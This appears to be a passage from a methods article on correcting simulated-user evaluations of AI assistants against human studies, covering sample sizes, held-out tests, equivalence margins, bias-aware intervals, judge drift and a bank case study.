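The calibrated judges explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. Lyu and Thompson then hid most of the human ratings and estimated the averages from the rest, with and without the judges' scores. The median ratio between the two standard errors was 1.00, and the intervals were wider with the judges at every budget. Using uncalibrated scores with a tuned weight changed the standard error by between −4% and +2%. The 4% reduction is close to the theoretical limit, since the standard error can fall by at most 4.3% when R² is 0.085.

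Each answer had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variance comes from disagreement between workers rather than judge error. A developer who also collects one rating per conversation would have the same problem. In the support example, an R² of 0.085 would save the company $60 on a $4,000 study.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger savings, though not in human work. Its method needed roughly 40% of the usual budget to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 to within about 5 points. The expensive rater in that test was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. The result therefore shows the savings possible when the two raters are closely matched.

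A simpler use of automatic scores may give most of the benefit. The company sorts its tasks into groups by simulated success, picks tasks from each group for real users in proportion to the group's size, and averages the real results, weighting each group by its size. Liu and colleagues tested this with judges on three sets of human preferences and on the question-answering systems, usually with human labels for a quarter of the items. After they sorted the items into ten groups, adding the best fixed linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1–5%. A single yes-or-no result per task gives only two groups, so forming ten with simulated users would require several simulated conversations per task.

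Liu and colleagues also counted pilot labels toward the budget, which weakened the case for elaborate methods. One such method used a pilot to choose further items. It beat random selection after the same pilot for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple grouping for only four.

### How many simulated conversations to run

Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the most economical mix of cheap and expensive ratings. For calibrated yes-or-no results, the share of simulated tasks that people should also attempt is

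√[(p_S/p_H) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²]

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. At the example's prices and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 17%, so 200 real conversations go with about 1,150 simulated ones. Below a correlation of about 0.1, the simulator isn't worth even its low price. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, take a similar approach to behavioural research, treating language-model predictions as possibly informative data and human subjects as the gold standard. According to Chen, Guo and Li, they also choose both sample sizes together under a cost constraint.

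Running many more simulated conversations at a single capability level only slightly reduces the number of real ones needed. At a correlation of 0.5, increasing the simulated conversations from 1,000 to 10,000 would cost $1,800 and reduce the real conversations needed from 158 to 151, saving $140.

Transferred estimates can need somewhat more simulated conversations, because they combine simulated results from several levels. The standard error of 2.4 points at level 2 leaves out chance error in the simulation. Including it, the standard error would be about 3.0 points with 1,000 simulated conversations per level, all on different tasks, and the break-even bias would fall from 2.5 to 1.8 points. Running 5,000 per level would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points for another $4,800. Using the same tasks at every level is a cheaper first step, because differences in task difficulty then largely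 cancel.

If the company does not correct the simulation, running too many simulated conversations can make a wrong result look more certain. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, illustrate this with simulated students. Suppose 40% of real students would answer a test question correctly, but 60% of simulated ones do. With only a few simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include 40%. In their example, the interval excludes 40% from about 18 answers onwards, and further answers only narrow it around the wrong value.

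For the support company, the same calculation gives a limit of about 600 conversations at the level 0 anchor, where the simulated and real rates differ by 4 points, and about 39 at the level 4 anchor, where they differ by 12. Above these limits, a typical 95% interval around the simulated rate no longer includes the real rate. A sample size that was safe for an early version can therefore produce a misleadingly narrow interval for a later one.

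Huang and colleagues choose how many simulated answers to use by testing on similar questions that real people have already answered. For each candidate number, they build a slightly widened interval from that many simulated answers to each question and check whether it contains the human average. They then choose the largest number for which the intervals rarely miss, both at that number and at every smaller one. The method assumes that the new question comes from the same pool as the old ones, which is doubtful for a more capable assistant.

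The method also needs many questions. Even under favourable conditions, the guaranteed coverage of a 95% interval falls by √(2/m), where m is the number of earlier questions. With 200 questions, the reduction is 10 percentage points. If the company used two anchor levels in place of questions, m would be 2 and the reduction would be 100 points, leaving no guaranteed coverage.

### When the method pays

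The method saves the most money when the company needs results for many levels between its anchors. Each additional level costs $200 in simulated conversations, compared with $4,000 plus set-up for a study with people. Before set-up, evaluating twelve versions would cost $14,400 with three anchors, compared with $48,000 for twelve human studies. If the company wanted only the result at level 2, it would need two anchors and three sets of simulations, which would cost $8,600, compared with $4,000 for a direct study.

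The correction can also be worthwhile when the anchors already exist. If the company has finished its studies at levels 0 and 4, an estimate for version 5 costs another $200. That estimate is at most as accurate as one from about 110 real conversations, or 58 if the gap model is wrong by 4 points. This may be enough to decide whether to run a real-user study of version 5.

Sometimes the company can't run a direct study because it can't yet show the target version to people, perhaps because that version is unfinished or has not passed a safety review. Wu and colleagues faced a similar limit, since no one can now run a new survey in a past year. They extended a human survey with ten waves between 2018 and 2023 to more than 50 simulated waves going back to 1990. Unlike them, the support company can test its estimate once version 5 is ready for real users.

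## Testing, updating and reporting the correction

Before relying on a transferred correction, the company can test it at a held-out level, one not used in the fit. It records its estimate of the real-user result at that level before running a study with people. In the example, the gaps at levels 0 and 4 give an estimate of 58% at level 2. Suppose the company then runs the study with 200 people using version 2, keeping the task mix and type of participant the same as before, and 63% of the conversations succeed. The discrepancy, estimate minus study result, is −5 points.

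### What a held-out level can show

The estimate has a standard error of 2.4 points and the study's result has one of 3.5, so the discrepancy between them has a standard error of √(2.4² + 3.5²), or about 4.2 points. The 95% interval for the discrepancy, −13 to +3, includes zero, so the discrepancy is not statistically significant.

This is poor evidence that the gap model fits, because the test would miss most errors of a realistic size. The smallest error that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 12 points here. Zhang and Yang (2026) apply the same rule to judges in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. If the gap at level 2 lies between the gaps at the anchors, the error can be at most 4 points, and the test would detect an error that large only 16% of the time.

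Economists have the same problem when they check whether two groups followed parallel trends before an event. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) reports that its check had only a 50% chance of detecting a difference in trends large enough to bias the estimated effect by 0.121 grade points. The conventional 95% interval for that effect ran from −0.080 to 0.088.

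A test at level 2 is also easy to pass, because three of the four simple gap models give the same 58% there, and so does a straight line between the two real results, which doesn't use the simulator. A study at level 2 can therefore reveal a bend in the gap, but it can't show that the simulator improves the estimate or that extrapolation is safe.

To test extrapolation, the company has to hold out a level at the end of the range. With 200 conversations at each of levels 0, 2 and 4, it could predict level 4 from the other two, but the difference between the predicted and measured results would have a standard error of 8.5 points, so the test would reliably detect only errors of about 24 points or more. If the company waited until people could use version 5 and tested the estimate there with 200 conversations, it could detect errors as small as about 14 or 15 points.

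The company also has to choose the gap model before it sees the held-out result. If it tries four models and keeps the one closest to 63%, it has used level 2 to fit the correction and can no longer use it as a test. Hullman and colleagues describe a stricter procedure for simulated participants, in which researchers define the full set of cases in advance and draw the test cases from it at random. A company could pick its held-out level at random from its existing versions, but the result would apply only to those versions, because the next release is not a random draw from them.

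After the test, the company can add level 2 to the fit, which moves the linear estimate at level 5 from 74% to about 76%. The 5-point discrepancy applies to the old fit, and the company has not yet tested the new one.

### Setting a margin in advance

To conclude that a correction is good enough, the company needs a test that it can fail through lack of data. It first sets an equivalence margin, the largest error it could accept, and then asks whether the results rule out anything larger. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, use the standard form of this test for simulated survey respondents. The simulation passes if the 90% interval for its error lies entirely inside the margin:

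|discrepancy| + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The margin should be the largest error that would not change what the company does. If that is 10 points, the correction in the example fails, because the 90% interval runs from −12 to +2. The interval includes zero, so the study has found no clear error, but it also extends past −10, so a serious error is still possible.

With a standard error of 4.2 points, the test could not pass with a margin below 7 points even if the discrepancy were zero. An 80% chance of passing when the gap model is exactly right requires about 310 real conversations at each of the three levels for a 10-point margin, and about 1,230 for a 5-point margin. Enlarging only the study at level 2 would leave the uncertainty from the two anchors, which alone rules out any margin below 3.9 points.

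Choosing the margin after seeing the data defeats its purpose. Zhang and Yang call a margin derived this way an exclusion bound. It shows which errors the data rule out, but not that the remaining errors are acceptable. The study at level 2 rules out errors larger than 12 points.

A pass can mean little if a much simpler prediction would also pass. Shao and colleagues reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. The predictions passed at a margin of 0.20 standard deviations in 58 comparisons, but a prediction of no effect also passed in 42 of those 58. The company can check for this by running the same test on its simplest alternative, the line between real results.

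### Intervals that allow for a wrong gap model

With the original two anchors, the 95% interval at level 5 is 66–82%, which accounts only for chance error. Reporting results from several gap models side by side is one way to show uncertainty about the gap model.

| Gap model | Estimate at level 5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | 80% | 75–85% |
| Gap linear in capability | 74% | 66–82% |
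| Real result linear in simulated result | 74.5% | 67–82% |
| Gap linear in log-odds | 76.8% | 69–83% |

The constant gap belongs in the table even though it misses both anchors, because the measured growth in the gap could be due to chance. Together the intervals cover 66–85%, but the true gap may not follow any of these shapes.

A more general method is to state a bound, B, on how far the true gap at the target may depart from the fitted curve. The company can simply add B to each side of the interval. If B is 4 points, 66–82% becomes 62–86%. This is slightly wider than necessary, because the error in the gap model can't push the estimate up and down at once. *Bias-Aware Inference in Regularized Regression Models* (2020) gives the exact version:

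estimate ± standard error × cv(B / standard error)

If a normal variable has mean t and standard deviation 1, its absolute value is below cv(t) 95% of the time. When t is 0, cv(t) is 1.96. With a bound of 4 points and a standard error of 4.1 points, cv(t) is about 2.6 and the interval is 63–85%.

Choosing B is the hard part. *Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap* (2026) states that the interval's guarantee holds only for departures within the bound, and is lost if the bound is estimated from the same results. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes two limits that the economists Rambachan and Roth place on departures from earlier trends. One allows a later departure of up to a chosen multiple of the largest earlier one, and the other limits how far later values can deviate from a straight line.

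The company could use the second method. If it believes growth beyond level 4 could be anywhere from 0 to 4 points per level, instead of the fitted 2, then B is 2 at level 5 and 4 at level 6. The first method can make the interval much wider. In the study of university grades, allowing a departure as large as the largest before the pandemic made the interval more than six times as wide.

If nobody can agree on a bound, the company can report how large B would have to be to overturn its conclusion. *Introducing the b-value* (2026) defines this value for estimates that combine biased and unbiased data. Suppose version 5 must succeed with at least 65% of real users. The lower end of its interval falls to 65% when B reaches about 2 points, so the claim that it meets the threshold depends on the gap model being accurate to within about 2 points.

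### What makes a correction expire

A correction that passed its test can stop being valid when something else changes. Five changes matter most.

| Change | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New simulating model or prompt | Old and new simulators give different results with the same old version of the assistant | Rerun the simulated conversations at all levels and keep the human results |
| New user population | Customers differ from the study participants in age, dialect or experience | Reweight the gaps if each group has its own; otherwise study the new group |
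| Changed tasks | An old version's simulated success differs between the old and new tasks | Restore the old mix, or have people do the new tasks at an anchor level |
| New assistant behaviour | Transcripts show new steps or tools, or more people give up | Study the new version with people |
| Target further from the anchors | The interval widens and the gap models disagree more | Study a newer version and use it as the highest anchor |

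A new simulator can change the success rate substantially. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested seven simulated users with the same assistant, GPT-5.5, on 375 customer-service tasks, and the average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. A simulator can also behave differently without changing the success rate much. The simulators' most common fault was giving information before the assistant had asked for it, which changed the success rate by only about 4 points on average. But in successful conversations, the assistant made about one fewer tool call when this happened. The company should therefore compare the conversations as well as the success rates.

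Switching to a new simulator doesn't always change scores much. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another benchmark with simulated users, a GPT-5.5 assistant's scores had standard deviations across simulating models of 2.2 and 1.4 points on two measures. A short comparison on an old version can show whether the company needs to redo the rest.

If a simulator also rates the assistant, the repair after an update depends on how its ratings changed. Zhang and Yang compared old and new versions of three judges on research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, and recalibration can remove most of that shift from the average. The new Gemma judge changed the order of the proposals, so they need to be rated again. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, which made it unusable for that task. Zhang and Yang suggest a trial of about 200 ratings before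 switching versions. The trial should include ordinary material, because the Gemma judge looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on specially chosen proposals but only 0.11 stricter on a wider set.

A change in the user population may not show up in the simulated results. In *Lost in Simulation*, success among participants aged 18 to 34 was 49% for speakers of Standard American English and 41% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, it was 52% and 33%, although the 33% comes from only 22 people. If a company's customers grow older, the gap between its simulated and real success rates could shrink slightly or widen a lot, depending on which dialect they speak.

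Distance from the anchors is the easiest change to track. With the original anchors and a linear gap, the standard error rises from 4.1 points at level 5 to 7.4 at level 8. These figures don't include any error from using the wrong gap model.

### Why re-rating old conversations is not enough

Companies often use a judge to monitor a live assistant. If the average score falls, either the assistant has become worse or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these causes with a fixed set of 200 answers that people have already rated. The current judge re-rates one of these answers for every five new items it monitors. Because the answers and the human ratings stay the same, the difference between the judge's ratings and the human ratings can change only if the judge has changed.

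Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which shifted most average ratings by less than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With only 50 answers, re-rated a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Li's method limits the chance of a false alarm to 10% however often the company checks. When nothing had changed, an ordinary significance test repeated after every new rating raised false alarms in 75% of runs on the first dataset.

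When Li made the assistant's answers worse and left the judge alone, the fixed set raised an alarm in only 2 of 60 runs, no more than when nothing had changed. This helps tell the two causes apart, but it also means the set can't detect a changed assistant. The support company could re-rate its 200 conversations from level 4 and find the same gap as before, even if the gap at level 5 had doubled, because the old set contains no conversations with version 5. Similarly, re-rating old fixes in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* would not have revealed that the unchanged judges were more lenient towards stronger agents.

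A simulated user that writes messages needs a slightly different check, because there is no finished text to re-rate. The company can keep an old version of the assistant running and repeat the simulated conversations with it. This check has the same limitation. Human ratings can also go out of date, as Li points out, so people should occasionally retest the old version too.

### A bank's comparison with live customers

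In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and live conversations for four versions of a card-delivery assistant at Nubank, a digital bank. Each version had 1,000 live conversations and 250 simulated ones. A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, checked every conversation for five kinds of failure. The table shows the average failure rate, so a positive gap here means the simulation makes the assistant look worse.

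| Version | Main features | Live | Simulated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.1, delivery queries | 40.8% | 33.1% | −7.7 |
| 2 | GPT-4.1, card selection and a block on recent duplicate reissues | 43.7% | 55.6% | +11.9 |
| 3 | GPT-5.1, new rules for routing and concise replies | 36.3% | 33.8% | −2.5 |
| 4 | GPT-5.2, address lookup and updates | 29.7% | 30.3% | +0.6 |

The simulation identified the best and worst versions, and its scores correlated with the live ones at 0.74. Alcobaça and colleagues did not try to transfer a correction, but their figures allow a held-out test. The gaps between simulated and live failure rates at versions 1, 3 and 4 lie almost exactly on a straight line, which predicts a gap of −5 points at version 2, but the measured gap was +11.9. The corrected failure rate would have been about 61%, which is off by 17 points, while the uncorrected simulation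 was off by 12. Chance can't explain an error that large, because the 95% margins on the individual rates are about 2 points or less.

Subtracting a constant gap does no better. When each version is left out in turn and corrected by the average gap of the other three, the average error rises from 5.7 to 7.6 points. The study covers only one product with four versions, and the live and simulated customers did not make identical requests, so part of the gap may come from the tasks. Still, the results are direct evidence against interpolating across versions that differ in what they do. Version 2's new rules for replacing cards may have caused the jump, though the study did not test this.

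The bank also found that live customers wrote a median of 19 words per conversation, while simulated customers wrote 111. Experts who weren't told which conversations were live correctly identified 42 of 50 live conversations and 35 of 50 simulated ones. The simulator invented the results of the assistant's tool calls, so the comparison could not cover delays, side effects or faults in the bank's own systems. A judge scored both sets of conversations, so the failure rates don't show whether customers thought their problems had been solved.

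Live experiments supplied some of that evidence. A new assistant, developed with simulation, raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 4.9 points and a satisfaction score by 36.7. But the experiment compared it with the old assistant, while the simulations had compared versions of the new one, so the results can't be used to calculate a gap.

In a later experiment that replaced the underlying model, satisfaction changed by −1.2 points (95% interval −4.0 to 1.6), and Alcobaça and colleagues concluded that the new model matched the old one. The data would support that conclusion with an equivalence margin of 4 points set in advance, but not with a margin of 2. Nubank uses simulation to decide which candidates to test in a live experiment, which requires less accuracy than replacing the experiment would.

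### What to report

A reader who wants to check or reuse a corrected result needs the following information:

- The quantity, the tasks and the rule for deciding success. Zhou and colleagues report conversational behaviour, task outcomes and ratings separately.
- The capability scale, with each version's position on it and any reason to think that the steps are unequal.
- The anchor levels, the dates of the human studies, and who took part. Zhou and colleagues, for example, give their participants' ages, sex and ethnic background and the site that recruited them.
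- The number of people, real conversations, simulated conversations and tasks at each level, and the effective sample size of each corrected estimate.
- The simulating model, its exact version, its prompt and its settings.
- The gap model, when the company chose it, and the estimates under the main alternatives.
- The held-out error, with its sign, its interval, the smallest error that the test could reliably detect, and the margin set in advance. If there was no held-out test, the report should say so.
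- Two intervals for each estimate, one for chance error alone and one that includes the stated bound on the gap model's error.
- A label on every result: measured with people, interpolated, or extrapolated, and for extrapolated results the distance from the nearest anchor.
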